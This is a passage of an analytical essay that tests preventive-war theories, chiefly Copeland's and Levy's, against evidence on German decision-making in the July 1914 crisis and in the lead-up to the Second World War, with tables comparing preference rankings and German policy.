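Germany had tried to keep up by passing a large army bill in 1913, but France then lengthened its military service and Russia adopted the Great Programme. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, the chief of the general staff, asked to expand the army further, but the War Ministry refused on financial grounds. In 1914 he told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them.

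Germany's long-run position looked even worse. Copeland points out that Russia had three times Germany's population and forty times its land, so it had far more potential power even though its industry lagged behind. Germany could not change that through reform, but it could have done more about the military balance. Trachtenberg cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who calculated that Germany was spending only 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence and blamed its political institutions for this. Germany was therefore partly responsible for the military gap that Moltke feared would exist by 1917, whatever one thinks about the gap that might have opened by 1940.

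### The crisis and Fischer's thesis

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Officers in Serbian military intelligence had helped arm the assassins. Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia but feared that Russia would defend it, so it asked Germany for support. On 5 and 6 July Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised that support in what historians call the "blank cheque".

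Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. Its invasion of Belgium the next day brought Britain into the war.

Fischer set off a bitter controversy in West Germany in the 1960s by arguing that his own country bore the main responsibility for the war. In *War of Illusions* (1969) he claimed that its leaders had decided on war in principle in December 1912 and used the murder at Sarajevo to start it. He thought they wanted world power and hoped that a successful war would strengthen the ruling classes against the socialists at home.

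Few historians still accept the domestic part of Fischer's thesis, that German leaders went to war to save the social order. Trachtenberg and Copeland both reject it. Bethmann predicted in June 1914 that a world war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might topple some thrones. Copeland keeps Fischer's claim that German leaders wanted a great war, but argues that their motive was fear of Russia.

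### Five outcomes

Copeland thinks historians have gone wrong by asking which governments were willing to fight. A government may be willing to fight because it prefers war to peace, or because it thinks peace is no longer possible. To tell these motives apart, he asks how each government would have ranked five outcomes: the status quo, a negotiated peace, a war confined to the Balkans, a continental war with its allies' support, and a continental war without that support.

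Copeland borrows two terms from game theory. A "chicken" player takes risks to make the other side give way, but prefers peace to war. A "deadlock" player prefers war to any peace on offer. He argues that by the summer of 1914 Germany was the only deadlock player among the great powers. Germany cared about Austria's support because Austrian troops would have to hold off part of the Russian army while German troops attacked France.

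| Germany's preference | Copeland | Levy | Trachtenberg, as Copeland describes him |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Continental war with Austria's support | Localised war | Localised war |
| Second | Localised war | Continental war, if Britain stays out | Negotiated peace |
| Third | Negotiated peace | Negotiated peace | Status quo |
| Fourth | Status quo | Status quo | Continental war with Austria's support |
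| Last | Continental war without Austria's support | World war against Britain as well | Continental war without Austria's support |

The middle column puts Levy's round-table remarks into the same form. He says that by late July Bethmann preferred even a continental war to a peace that favoured Austria, but considered war with Britain the worst outcome. Copeland leaves Britain out of his list for simplicity.

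The blank cheque cannot show whether Copeland or Levy is right. In both of their rankings, Germany prefers either a localised war or a continental war to peace, so it should encourage Austria however likely Russia is to intervene, as long as Britain stays neutral. In the ranking that Copeland attributes to Trachtenberg, Germany's choice depends on how likely Russia is to intervene. Suppose Germany valued a localised war at 100, the status quo at 40 and a continental war at 0. It should then support an Austrian attack only if it thought the war had more than a 40 per cent chance of remaining localised.

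To decide between Copeland and Levy, historians need evidence that Berlin passed up a chance to keep the war small, or that it gave something up to try to keep it small.

### Germany's restraint in 1912–13

Copeland begins with a crisis that ended peacefully. During the First Balkan War, Austria and Russia kept troops ready on their common border from December 1912 to March 1913, and Germany held Austria back. On 10 February 1913 Bethmann wrote to the Austrian foreign minister, Count Berchtold, that Russia could hardly stand by if Austria attacked Serbia. He called it a grave error to force a solution when conditions might become more favourable. Moltke wrote to Conrad, his Austrian counterpart, that a European war had to come sooner or later but that "the aggression must come from the Slavs".

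Copeland concludes that Berlin intended to fight a war but was postponing it because Germany still had to enlarge its army and finish widening the Kiel Canal for its newest battleships. By the summer of 1914 Germany was ready, and it pushed Austria toward war.

Moltke's letter fits this account well. Bethmann's is less clear because he wrote of settling the conflict under better conditions, which might have meant diplomacy. Copeland also cites Bethmann's letter as evidence that he knew an attack on Serbia would bring in Russia. But Trachtenberg makes the good point that Bethmann was trying to restrain Austria in early 1913, so he had a reason to stress the danger of Russian intervention, whatever he privately thought the odds were.

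Röhl instead attributes Germany's restraint in 1912 to the prospect of fighting Britain. In November of that year German leaders promised to back Austria in a war with Russia. On 3 December the British minister Lord Haldane warned the German ambassador that Britain would not let Germany crush France. Five days later the Kaiser met his generals and admirals at what historians call the "war council". Moltke wanted war "the sooner the better", the naval chief Alfred von Tirpitz asked for eighteen months' delay, and Germany withdrew its promise to Austria. Röhl's explanation fits Levy's ranking, which puts a war with Britain last, at least as well as it fits Copeland's.

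Fischer treated the war council as the moment when Germany decided on a later war. Otte objects that Bethmann was absent and mocked the meeting, and that no systematic preparation for war followed. Röhl now also rejects the idea that the council set a date, though he still thinks it revealed how German leaders reasoned. Trachtenberg notes that by 1988 even Fischer denied having claimed that the council planned the war. The crisis of 1912–13 is good evidence that Austria would not attack without German support, but it does not show that Bethmann spent the next eighteen months waiting for a chance to go to war.

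### Riezler's diary

Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's secretary and confidant, recorded their conversations in a diary. According to the entry for 6 July, the day after the Kaiser first promised to support Austria, Bethmann said that Russia's military power was growing rapidly and that Austria was weakening. He thought action against Serbia could lead to a world war, which he expected to overturn everything that existed, whoever won. He believed the future belonged to Russia, which was becoming "a heavier and heavier nightmare".

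The entry is strong evidence that Bethmann feared decline and knew what he was risking. It also counts against the theory that he wanted war as a cure for domestic unrest. Copeland reads it as a clear statement that Russia's growth made general war necessary. But Bethmann says only that an attack on Serbia *can* lead to a world war, which he could also have said if he hoped Russia would stay out.

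The entry for 8 July matters more to Copeland's ranking. Bethmann said that if war came "from the East", so that Germany was fighting for Austria rather than Austria for Germany, Germany had a prospect of winning. If war did not come, because the tsar did not want it or France advised peace, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting the Entente, the alignment of Russia, France and Britain.

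Copeland's argument depends on reading the word "still" in Bethmann's remark to mean that war was his first choice and a diplomatic victory his second. This is a natural reading, but Bethmann may simply have been reassuring himself that the policy would succeed either way. Nothing in the remark suggests that he would have refused a diplomatic victory.

Historians have doubts about the diary too. Schuker calls the excerpts published in 1972 "bowdlerized". Since the 1980s others have questioned whether Riezler wrote the July entries at the time, because they survive on loose sheets while he kept much of the diary in notebooks. If he revised them later, the general picture of an anxious chancellor could still be accurate, but the choice of a single adverb would be very weak evidence.

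On 22 August 1914 Riezler wrote to his fiancée, in a letter published in 2016, that the war was not exactly intended but that the government had taken it into account, and that it had broken out at the most favourable moment. Schuker cites the letter as confirmation of Fischer's case. It supports the view that Bethmann accepted the risk of war and saw advantages in fighting soon, but "not exactly intended" fits poorly with the claim that he preferred war to every other outcome.

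### The last days of peace

In late July Bethmann and Moltke persuaded the army to delay mobilisation until Russia had ordered a general mobilisation. News of the Russian order arrived on the morning of 31 July, and a Bavarian general saw "beaming faces everywhere" at the War Ministry. Admiral von Müller, the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, wrote that the government had managed brilliantly to make Germany look like the victim of an attack.

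Copeland explains the delay by his ranking. If Russia seemed to be the aggressor, Austria would fight and German workers would support the war. But a government that merely expected war would want the same advantages. Trachtenberg quotes notes from a French cabinet meeting of 30 July that recommend letting the Germans put themselves in the wrong. President Raymond Poincaré wrote that no declaration of war had ever met with such satisfaction as Germany's on 3 August. The delay shows that Berlin had stopped expecting peace, or stopped valuing it highly, but it is weak evidence of what Berlin had wanted three weeks earlier.

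The declaration of war on Russia is harder to explain away. On 31 July Germany threatened to mobilise unless Russia stopped mobilising within twelve hours. The ultimatum did not mention war, although Bethmann was already preparing a declaration. Germany planned no serious fighting against Russia for several weeks, so declaring war on 1 August brought no military advantage. The civilian leaders hid the decision from every senior soldier except Moltke. Bethmann afterwards told the angry generals that international law required a declaration, but Germany broke international law on 4 August by invading neutral Belgium.

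Copeland infers that Bethmann wanted to stop Austria and Russia from reaching a last-minute settlement. He also cites a senior official in the German foreign ministry, who reportedly let slip that the government's only fear was that Russia would back down. The British ambassador in St Petersburg heard this through a neutral diplomat. The report passed through several people before the ambassador published it in his memoirs, so the declaration itself is better evidence.

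Germany's declaration of war on Russia on 1 August is probably Copeland's best evidence, because it ended the chance of a negotiated peace when Berlin had no pressing military reason to do so. But the war plan may also explain the declaration, since it required Germany to attack France at once, and a war with Russia gave Germany a reason to attack Russia's ally. A localised war was hardly possible by then, so the declaration can show that Bethmann preferred continental war to negotiation on 1 August, as Levy thinks too, but not that he had preferred it to a localised war in early July.

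Copeland's last piece of evidence is a remark Moltke made on 1 August. The Kaiser had just signed the mobilisation order when he heard, wrongly, that Britain was offering to keep France neutral. Overjoyed, he wanted to halt the advance in the west. Moltke protested that this would throw the army into disarray and added, in Copeland's translation, "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well." Müller, who recorded the remark, noted no reaction from the others in the room. Copeland concludes that they either shared Moltke's fear of peace or already knew about it.

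The remark is much better evidence of Moltke's views than of the others'. They may have kept quiet because he was upset, or because they had more urgent things to discuss. The Kaiser was doing the opposite of what Moltke wanted. He did not want to call off the war with Russia, but he was delighted to avoid one with France, which suggests that he was not determined to fight both.

Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* gives better evidence about Moltke than this one outburst. She finds that he called for war too often, and with too much conviction, for historians to dismiss it as the fierce talk of a weak man trying to seem decisive, as older accounts do. He also had the Kaiser's trust and used it to influence policy. The record is thin because Moltke's son burned most of his papers in 1945 and his widow had heavily edited his published letters. If his widow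 removed anything, it was probably evidence that he had wanted war.

In 1905 Moltke predicted that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting, and on 28 July 1914 he wrote that the coming war would destroy the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades. He still wanted the war because he thought Germany's chances would only get worse, which is an almost purely preventive motive.

### Preventive thinking in France and Russia

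Trachtenberg agrees that the preventive motive influenced Germany. Bethmann admitted in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", since the military had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years. Trachtenberg objects to blaming Germany on these grounds, because he finds similar thinking among its enemies.

In early 1913 General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, thought it was a good time for war because France and Russia were ready and Austria was in confusion. On 30 July 1914 he wrote that France would never have a better strategic opportunity. French leaders also had a political reason to agree, since they could count on Russia in a war over Serbia, but Russia might stay out of a purely Franco-German quarrel. On 6 August Poincaré feared that Germany would accept an American offer to mediate.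 Peace would have left Germany as strong as before and exposed France to new threats.

Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, reportedly told the prime minister in 1912 that war was unavoidable and that Russia would benefit from starting it soon. But Trachtenberg warns against taking this at face value. During the July crisis, Sukhomlinov talked tough in official meetings while making sure the foreign minister heard privately how weak the army was.

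Copeland replies that Germany could have had peace but chose war because it feared what peace would bring, whereas France and Russia thought by late July that Germany had already made war unavoidable. Their only remaining choice was whether to fight together or separately. He argues that if peace had been possible, France would have preferred it until at least 1917, when Russia's railways would be ready. He also notes that France pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the border, which a government looking for a pretext to fight would not have done.

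This is convincing on the question of who wanted war. Most of Trachtenberg's quotations date from the end of July or later, and Poincaré's remark about mediation dates from after the war began. Castelnau's comments are from 1913, but Schuker says Castelnau had no influence on policy, and that the historian Stefan Schmidt found no responsible French official who proposed using a Balkan crisis as an excuse for preventive war. France had 41 million people and Germany 68 million, so a French attack without Russia would have been close to suicidal.

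Copeland says that true preventive thinking does not treat war as inevitable. But Moltke, the most determined advocate of preventive war in Berlin, told Conrad in 1913 that a European war had to come, so by Copeland's test he was not thinking preventively. Levy's definition avoids this problem because it includes leaders who believe that war is coming anyway. It also covers French leaders who feared that Russia might not support them next time. Moltke expected war because he predicted a distant clash between races, whereas the French leaders expected it because of what Germany and Austria were doing that week.

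In 2014 the political scientist Jack Snyder asked how 1914 could have seemed a good year for war to several opposing powers at once. If power was shifting toward Russia and France, they should have wanted to wait for the same reason that Germany wanted to hurry. In a 2015 reply, Levy questioned whether every power did favour 1914. Trachtenberg's evidence suggests that part of the answer is that the two sides considered different things. Germany looked at the size and speed of the Russian army, which would improve by 1917. French leaders also considered whether Russia would fight at all, and a Balkan quarrel made that unusually certain in 1914. Both sides could therefore see an advantage in fighting that year without either misjudging the number of soldiers. Castelnau believed that the French army would be better prepared in a year, although he did not tell the government so.

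### Whether Russia was a threat

Schuker accepts that Germany wanted to strike first but denies that it faced much of a threat. German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. Russia might have expanded in another direction or collapsed in a revolution. He does not think a state can reasonably call a war preventive if the danger is vague and its date unknown.

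Some Germans made this argument at the time. Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, reminded Jagow that the general staff had talked about a Russian attack since Bismarck's day and that it had never come. He argued that Russia's interests lay in the east and that it had no motive to attack Germany. The banker Max Warburg and the shipping magnate Albert Ballin told the Kaiser that Germany was growing stronger every year and could wait.

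Under Levy's definition, the war could be preventive even if these men were right, because the motive depends on what leaders believed. Jervis, who introduced the forum, thinks German fears "do not look unreasonable" to a scholar of international relations. A government that waited until Russia was much stronger would have had few options if Russia then behaved badly.

But Schuker's objection does weaken Copeland's argument. Bethmann and Ballin knew much the same facts about Russia but drew opposite conclusions. Schuker traces the government's pessimism to a belief, common among the German elite, that a struggle between Germans and Slavs was unavoidable. If that belief led the government to treat an uncertain threat as certain, then the balance of power does not explain the war by itself. A less fatalistic government might have done nothing about the same Russian railways. Copeland's theory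 holds such beliefs constant, so it cannot be used to judge how much they contributed.

### A localised war as the first choice

Levy thinks German leaders hoped for a war between Austria and Serbia alone. They expected it to strengthen Austria, their only great-power ally, and thought it might break up the Entente, though they never worked out exactly how. They were willing to risk a continental war to get this local one. Many also saw advantages in a continental war that began over Serbia, because Austria was sure to take part.

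Germany's advice to Austria suggests that Berlin wanted Russia to stay out of the war. Berlin urged Vienna to attack quickly, while the murder of Franz Ferdinand was fresh and other governments might tolerate a punishment of Serbia. Speed improved the chance that Russia would not intervene. A diary record of the German leaders' discussion on 5 July, which Trachtenberg cites, reports a general view that Russia would stay out if Austria moved fast. Not all German officials were so optimistic. Arthur Zimmermann, the undersecretary in the foreign ministry, apparently put the chance of a general war at 90 per cent.

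On 18 July Jagow explained the policy in a letter to Lichnowsky. He argued that Russia was not yet ready to fight, but that in a few years it would overwhelm Germany with its army, railways and Baltic fleet. He believed that France and Britain did not want war now, so he still hoped to keep the conflict local. He wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not recoil if the opportunity arose. Schuker and Trachtenberg disagree about whether Fischer summarised this letter fairly. The letter itself is close to Levy's ranking, in which a localised war comes first and a continental war is an acceptable second.

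Levy's best evidence comes from the night of 29 July, when Bethmann learned from London that Britain would intervene in a war between Germany and France. He sent a series of telegrams urging Austria to occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and then stop and negotiate. At one point he threatened to abandon Austria. He was too late, because Austria had already declared war, Russia was preparing to mobilise, and Moltke was urging the Austrians to go ahead.

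Copeland argues that Bethmann never wavered and that Berlin manipulated the diplomacy so that no settlement could succeed. On this reading, Bethmann's telegrams urging Austria to show restraint were insincere and meant to put the blame on Russia. But Copeland also says that Berlin worried throughout July that Austria would back down. If so, Bethmann would have taken a large risk by pretending to restrain Austria, because Austria might have listened.

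Levy's account also has a weak point, which is its assumption that Bethmann had been counting on Britain to stay out. Otte cites a conversation with the Bavarian envoy, a few days before the murder, in which Bethmann seems to have expected Britain to fight if Germany attacked France. If so, the news from London should not have changed his mind. Levy suggests, though he admits he is not certain, that Bethmann expected Britain to join in eventually, but too late to save France. Otte thinks that Bethmann had no plan for a preventive war and blundered into a catastrophe by letting Austria set the pace.

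### What is left of Copeland's theory

On balance, the evidence favours Levy's ranking for Bethmann and Copeland's for Moltke. Nothing from early July shows Bethmann rejecting a localised war he could have had, and the telegrams of 29 July suggest he would have accepted a compromise to avoid fighting Britain. By 1 August he had gone back to preparing for war, but by then his choices were much worse.

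Even if Bethmann ranked a localised war first, much of Copeland's theory holds. Germany brought on the war while it was the strongest military power in a multipolar system. Its leaders feared decline relative to Russia and preferred a continental war to continued peace. Their fear of Russia still counts against Organski, since Germany's challenge to Britain explains little about what its leaders said in July.

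Copeland could no longer claim that Germany set out to start a major war, only that it started a crisis knowing that a major war might follow. His theory allows for that, as in the earlier survival example, where starting a crisis could be a better choice than attacking at once. The July crisis would then belong with the dangerous crises of the Cold War, except that it led to war. Germany would no longer be a clear case of a declining state that chose major war over every alternative.

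German leaders' preference for a localised war also makes it less clear that they thought their decline was irreversible. Defeating Serbia would not have reduced Russia's population or stopped it from building railways. If Bethmann thought that a stronger Austria and a divided Entente would make Germany safe, he believed the decline could be remedied, whereas Copeland expects major war mainly when leaders believe it cannot. Copeland could answer that Bethmann tried the less dangerous remedy first but had little faith in it, which would fit the gloomy tone of Riezler's diary.

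Copeland attributes to Trachtenberg the view that Germany preferred the status quo to a continental war. If so, the war was not preventive in Copeland's sense, and fear of decline explains only why Germany took the risk. Levy's evidence that Bethmann preferred a continental war even to a favourable peace counts against this view, provided that Bethmann expected Britain to stay out or to arrive too late.

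Copeland's method also assumes that Germany had a single ranking of outcomes. If Moltke wanted a continental war while Bethmann hoped to avoid one, what Germany did depended partly on how much influence Moltke had over Bethmann and the Kaiser. Schuker insists that the civilians made the final decision, and Mombauer replies in effect that the civilians had come to think like soldiers. Levy's condition about military influence covers this disagreement, which Copeland's theory does not account for.

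## Germany in 1939 and the powers that faced it

Copeland argues that the Second World War had the same root cause as the First. In 1939, as in July 1914, Germany was near its military peak but had fewer people and less land than Russia, by then the core of the Soviet Union. According to Copeland, Germany's leaders started each war only once they saw that the country was declining, and they attacked before their advantage ran out.

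The Second World War followed a series of German gains. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Treaty of Versailles still limited the army to 100,000 men. He rearmed, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. At Munich that September, Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. In March 1939 he broke the agreement by occupying Prague, and Britain and France promised to defend Poland. Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union on 23 August and invaded Poland on 1 September. Britain and France declared war two days later. Germany conquered France in 1940 and attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941.

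The Soviet Union had about twice Germany's population and had been building heavy industry rapidly since 1928. Hitler sometimes gave its growth as a reason for haste. In a secret memorandum of August 1936, he wrote that Soviet military strength was increasing every year, and he demanded that the German army and economy be ready for war within four years. The memorandum is among the best evidence for Copeland's argument, but in it Hitler also described the Soviet threat as the work of a Jewish conspiracy, and his estimate of the Red Army is hard to separate from that belief.

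### The Hossbach memorandum

On 5 November 1937 Hitler met his foreign minister, his war minister and the heads of the three armed services in Berlin. Wright and Stafford explain in *A Blueprint for World War* that the service chiefs had wanted the meeting because a steel shortage was holding rearmament far behind its targets. Hitler began instead with a long statement on foreign policy. Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, Hitler's military adjutant, wrote up the minutes five days later. The German Historical Institute's *Summary of Hitler’s Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* is a translation of them.

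Hitler claimed that 85 million Germans were living in too small a space. He argued that they could not grow enough food and that their imports crossed seas Britain controlled. He thought colonies would not help, so Germany would have to take farmland in Europe by force, and the only questions left were when and how.

He set 1943–45 as the latest date, because he expected Germany's position to get worse after that. He gave several reasons:

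- Other countries were rearming, so Germany's relative strength would fall.
- German weapons would become obsolete, and its "special weapons" would not stay secret.
- The army could no longer draft older, untrained men to enlarge its reserves.
- Any year might bring a food crisis, and Germany lacked the foreign currency to import its way out.
- The Nazi movement and its leaders were getting older.

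The first reason is a clear case of Levy's preventive motivation. But Hitler explained why he wanted a war before he discussed its timing. The expected decline accounts for his deadline much better than for his decision to fight.

He also said he would attack Austria and Czechoslovakia earlier if a domestic crisis tied down the French army, or if France went to war with another state, probably Italy. He thought such a war possible by the summer of 1938. In both cases he would have been exploiting his opponents' distraction rather than escaping a decline. He asked where Germany "could achieve the greatest gain at the lowest cost", a question that a conqueror might ask even if his country were rising.

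Hitler did not include Russia's growth among his reasons for haste. He mentioned Russia mainly as a state that might intervene, and he doubted even this because Russia had to worry about Japan. He talked more about Britain and France as opponents. Copeland could answer that the meeting was about the first steps of a longer plan, and that the generals already knew Hitler's views on Russia. This is possible, but Hitler asked his listeners to treat his statement as his last will, and it covered even Irish independence and the fall of Rome. If Soviet growth had been his main reason for war, he would probably have mentioned it.

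The German Historical Institute overstates the case when it introduces the minutes as proof that Hitler intended to start a European war as soon as possible. When General Werner von Fritsch, the head of the army, offered to cancel a holiday due to begin five days later, Hitler told him that war was not so close. Hitler may also have exaggerated, since he was speaking to men who had come to complain about steel. The historian Ferguson accepts A. J. P. Taylor's argument that Hitler improvised through the crises of the mid-1930s, but thinks it is not hard to discover what Hitler wanted to gain.

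### Hitler's statements in 1939

Hitler reasoned in much the same way days before the war. On 22 August 1939 he told his senior commanders that Germany could hold out economically for only a few more years, and that its favourable position would be gone in two or three. He added that much depended on his own life, which could end at any time. He feared only that someone would propose mediation at the last moment. Moltke had similarly feared a peaceful outcome on 1 August 1914.

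The surviving notes of the speech differ. Knox (2021) quotes a version in which Hitler admired Genghis Khan for driving millions of women and children to their deaths "with a joyful heart". That version reached an American journalist through an informant, and historians trust it less than the others. Even in the more reliable notes, Hitler told his commanders to act brutally and without pity, and he sounded as if he expected to win, unlike Bethmann in his anxious remarks to Riezler.

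On 23 November, after defeating Poland, Hitler told his generals that time favoured the enemy and that he wanted to attack in the west soon. He thought the Soviet Union was harmless for the moment but might not stay so. This supports Copeland's argument more than anything in the Hossbach minutes does. He planned to defeat France first and then turn east, roughly as the Schlieffen Plan had proposed.

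The pact with Stalin, the Soviet leader, can fit the same plan, because it let Germany avoid fighting on two fronts. But it conceded a lot to the country whose growth the German government supposedly feared above all else. Stalin gained eastern Poland and a free hand in most of the Baltic region, and Germany later sent him machinery and weapons in return for grain, oil and other raw materials.

It is also unclear how large a war Hitler expected in September 1939. He hoped the Nazi-Soviet pact would frighten Britain and France into abandoning Poland. He postponed the invasion on 25 August, when Britain signed an alliance with Poland and Italy told him it was not ready to fight, but went ahead a week later. Like Germany's leaders in 1914, he risked a general war to get a smaller one. In his case, though, the smaller war was a step towards further wars he already wanted.

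### The generals and the odds

At the 1937 meeting, Fritsch and the war minister, Werner von Blomberg, insisted that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. Fritsch estimated that a war with Italy would occupy only about twenty French divisions, leaving France clearly superior on the German border. Blomberg pointed out that Germany's western fortifications were almost worthless, while Czech fortifications resembled the Maginot Line, the French defences against Germany. The four German motorised divisions intended for the west could barely move.

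In *The Nazi Menace*, Hett describes some of the generals as unnerved by Hitler's plans, but Hossbach recorded no objection from them to conquest itself. Within three months Hitler had removed Blomberg, Fritsch and the foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, who had also expressed doubts. General Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, resigned in August 1938 because he expected an attack on Czechoslovakia to start a general war that Germany would lose.

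Levy expects the preventive motive to be more dangerous when soldiers have more influence. That fits 1914, when Moltke pressed for war and some civilians hesitated, but not 1937–38, when the soldiers urged caution and Hitler, a civilian, overruled them. The effect of soldiers' influence therefore depends on how they judge their chances. Beck and Fritsch might have agreed to a preventive war if they had expected to win it.

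Kugler and Domke estimate that Germany in 1939–40 was almost twice as strong as Britain and France combined, and Knox describes a German army that was at first far superior to its opponents in skill and power. Both support the claim that Germany attacked from great strength. But the estimate covers the power that states actually brought to bear, which nobody could know beforehand, and in the autumn of 1939 several leading German generals still thought an attack on France would fail. Copeland's theory is about what leaders expect, so figures like these are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

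Their estimate for 1941–42 is more useful to him, because Germany by then controlled most of the continent but still only matched the Soviet Union in the east. If the figures are right, Soviet strength was a serious obstacle to German domination of Europe. But they do not show whether Hitler attacked because he feared that strength. He and many of his generals expected to defeat the Soviet Union within months, partly because they badly underestimated it.

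### A race that Germany started

In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the economic historian Adam Tooze attributes the timing of the war to an arms race that Germany was losing. Germany had begun to rearm early and on a huge scale. By 1939 it was short of foreign currency, and the government cut the armed forces' steel supplies so that industry could export more. Britain and France were now rearming quickly, with support from American industry. Hitler could expect the military balance to worsen, so he had little to gain by waiting.

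Suppose Germany has 100 units of modern weapons and adds 20 a year. Britain and France together have 60 but add 30 a year. Germany's advantage is 1.67 to 1 at the start, 1.17 to 1 after two years, and gone after four. A German leader determined to fight would want to do it at once.

But if Britain and France felt less threatened and added only 12 units a year, Germany would keep its advantage of 1.67 to 1 for all four years. In this example, Germany's decline depends entirely on how its rivals react to it. In reality, Britain also had to arm against Japan and Italy. Still, Germany was the main reason that Britain and France were rearming, and much of what Hitler feared in 1937 resulted from his own policy.

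| What Hitler expected by 1943–45 | How far German policy was responsible |
|---|---|
| Other states catch up in armaments | Largely, since they were arming mainly against Germany |
| German weapons become obsolete | Largely, since Germany had armed before its rivals |
| Germany cannot pay for food imports | Partly, since rearmament used up foreign currency, though Germany had needed food imports before 1933 |
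| Hitler and his party grow old | This was a problem only for plans that relied on them |

Under Levy's definition, Hitler had the preventive motivation if he expected the military balance to turn against Germany and attacked partly for that reason, even though he had provoked the shift himself.

Copeland's theory requires a decline that leaders see as deep and inevitable. In 1937 and 1939, Hitler talked most about falling behind in the arms race, which doesn't fit the theory because it is closer to what Copeland calls a power oscillation. Decline relative to a growing Soviet Union does fit, but it appears less often in the record. Copeland could reply that Germany was losing the arms race because its economic base was too small, and that America's resources added to the problem. This would make the decline deep but not inevitable, because Hitler could have relieved the pressure by giving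 up his plans for conquest.

The theory also loses much of its content if every decline that an aggressor brings on itself counts. Conquerors usually alarm their neighbours into arming, so almost any conqueror could then count as a declining state.

In Fearon's model, the declining state cannot trust the rising state's promises. In 1939 Britain and France were the rising states, and they had reason to distrust the promises of Germany, whose advantage was about to shrink. Hitler had called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe, but then occupied Prague. After that, he could hardly have persuaded Britain and France to agree to slow their rearmament, even if he had wanted to.

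### Conquest as a sufficient cause

Many historians think Hitler's aims are enough to explain the war. GIWPS, an institute at Georgetown University, summarises the historian Zara Steiner's view that Hitler intended war from the start and that only war could have stopped him. She thinks ideology is what distinguished his era from earlier struggles for control of Europe.

Copeland holds ideology constant and asks what any security-seeking German government would have done. German policy before Hitler gives some idea of the answer. Ferguson notes that Germany was friendly to the Soviet Union and hostile to Poland throughout the 1920s, and that Hitler reversed both policies within little more than a year of taking power. Russia's population and territory had hardly changed. Its industry was growing, but the change of government in Berlin explains such a quick reversal much more easily. Germany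 was still weak when Hitler changed course, so Copeland cannot argue that earlier governments held back only because the country was too weak to fight.

Hitler called for conquest in the east long before he could have feared Soviet industry. In *Mein Kampf*, written in the mid-1920s, he described Russia as ripe for collapse and therefore a good place to find land. If Russia's weakness and its strength were both reasons to attack it, changes in its power cannot have been the main cause of the attack.

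Copeland's theory still has two advantages over an explanation that relies only on Hitler's aims. Those aims changed little between 1933 and 1939, so they cannot by themselves explain why he went to war when he did, and the military balance helps explain the timing. Ideology also explains less about the conservative officers who built and led the army. Many of them wanted to overturn the Versailles settlement and make Germany the strongest power in Europe without being devoted Nazis. Some would have supported a war under another leader, though that war would probably have been smaller and later.

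Historians of Nazi Germany have had a similar argument about how much Hitler himself mattered. Library of Social Science's *Hitler's Master Plan* distinguishes "intentionalists", who trace the regime's actions to Hitler's will, from "functionalists", who think the environment he had helped to create limited his choices. Tim Mason, a functionalist, argued that economic and social strains at home pushed Hitler into war in 1939. Tooze's evidence on steel and foreign currency supports the view that Hitler was under pressure. But the pressure came from preparing for war, and another German leader could have responded by cutting the arms budget.

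Hitler was also unusually willing to gamble. Ferguson quotes him as saying that he had played *va banque*, or staked everything, all his life. A more cautious leader with the same forecast might have kept Austria and the Sudetenland and stopped. Hitler's fear of dying before he had finished also made him impatient, as rising states may be in Organski's theory, but his age had nothing to do with Germany's relative power.

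The best explanation of the war is therefore that Hitler wanted conquest and hurried because he feared losing Germany's military advantage. The preventive motive contributed to the outbreak of war in 1939, but it mattered less than in 1914. Bethmann would have had little reason to fight if he had not feared Russia, whereas Hitler would have wanted land even if Germany's advantage had been secure.

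### The power transition reading

Organski's theory fits some of Hitler's language in 1937 better than Copeland's does. Hitler complained that "satiated nations" had no interest in Germany's need for land, and he saw Britain and France as opposed to any increase in German strength. This matches Organski's account of a dissatisfied challenger facing the defenders of the existing order. Germany had passed Britain in total output, but Organski and Kugler could point out that it had not overtaken Britain and its allies together.

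Hitler also thought that Britain was in long-term decline. He argued that Britain, with only 45 million people at home, could not hold its empire by force forever. He was prepared to delay demanding colonies until Britain was in trouble and Germany was "armed and strong". Copeland says a rising state should wait in this way. But Hitler refused to wait in Europe, where he expected the balance to turn against him by 1943–45.

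Hitler saw Germany as rising relative to Britain over several decades but declining relative to its armed neighbours over the next few years. Power transition theory explains his hostility to the existing order, and Levy's account of the preventive motive explains his hurry. Neither explanation depends on the fear of Russia that Copeland considers fundamental.

### Why Britain and France did not strike first

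A few years earlier, Britain and France had been the declining states. In 1933 France had a far larger army than Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles barred from having tanks or an air force. But Germany had about 25 million more people than France and much more industry, so French leaders could see that their advantage would disappear once Germany rearmed.

Four days after he became chancellor in 1933, Hitler told his generals that rearmament would be the most dangerous period. If France had real statesmen, he said, it would attack before Germany was ready. Józef Piłsudski, Poland's leader, reportedly sounded out the French that year about joint action, although historians disagree about whether he made a serious proposal. France did not attack while Germany rearmed.

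| Date | What Germany did | How Britain and France responded |
|---|---|---|
| October 1933 | Left the League of Nations and the Geneva disarmament conference | Went on looking for an agreement to limit arms |
| March 1935 | Announced an air force and conscription, in breach of the Versailles treaty | Protested jointly with Italy; in June Britain signed a treaty that let Germany enlarge its navy |
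| March 1936 | Sent troops into the Rhineland | Condemned the move but used no force |

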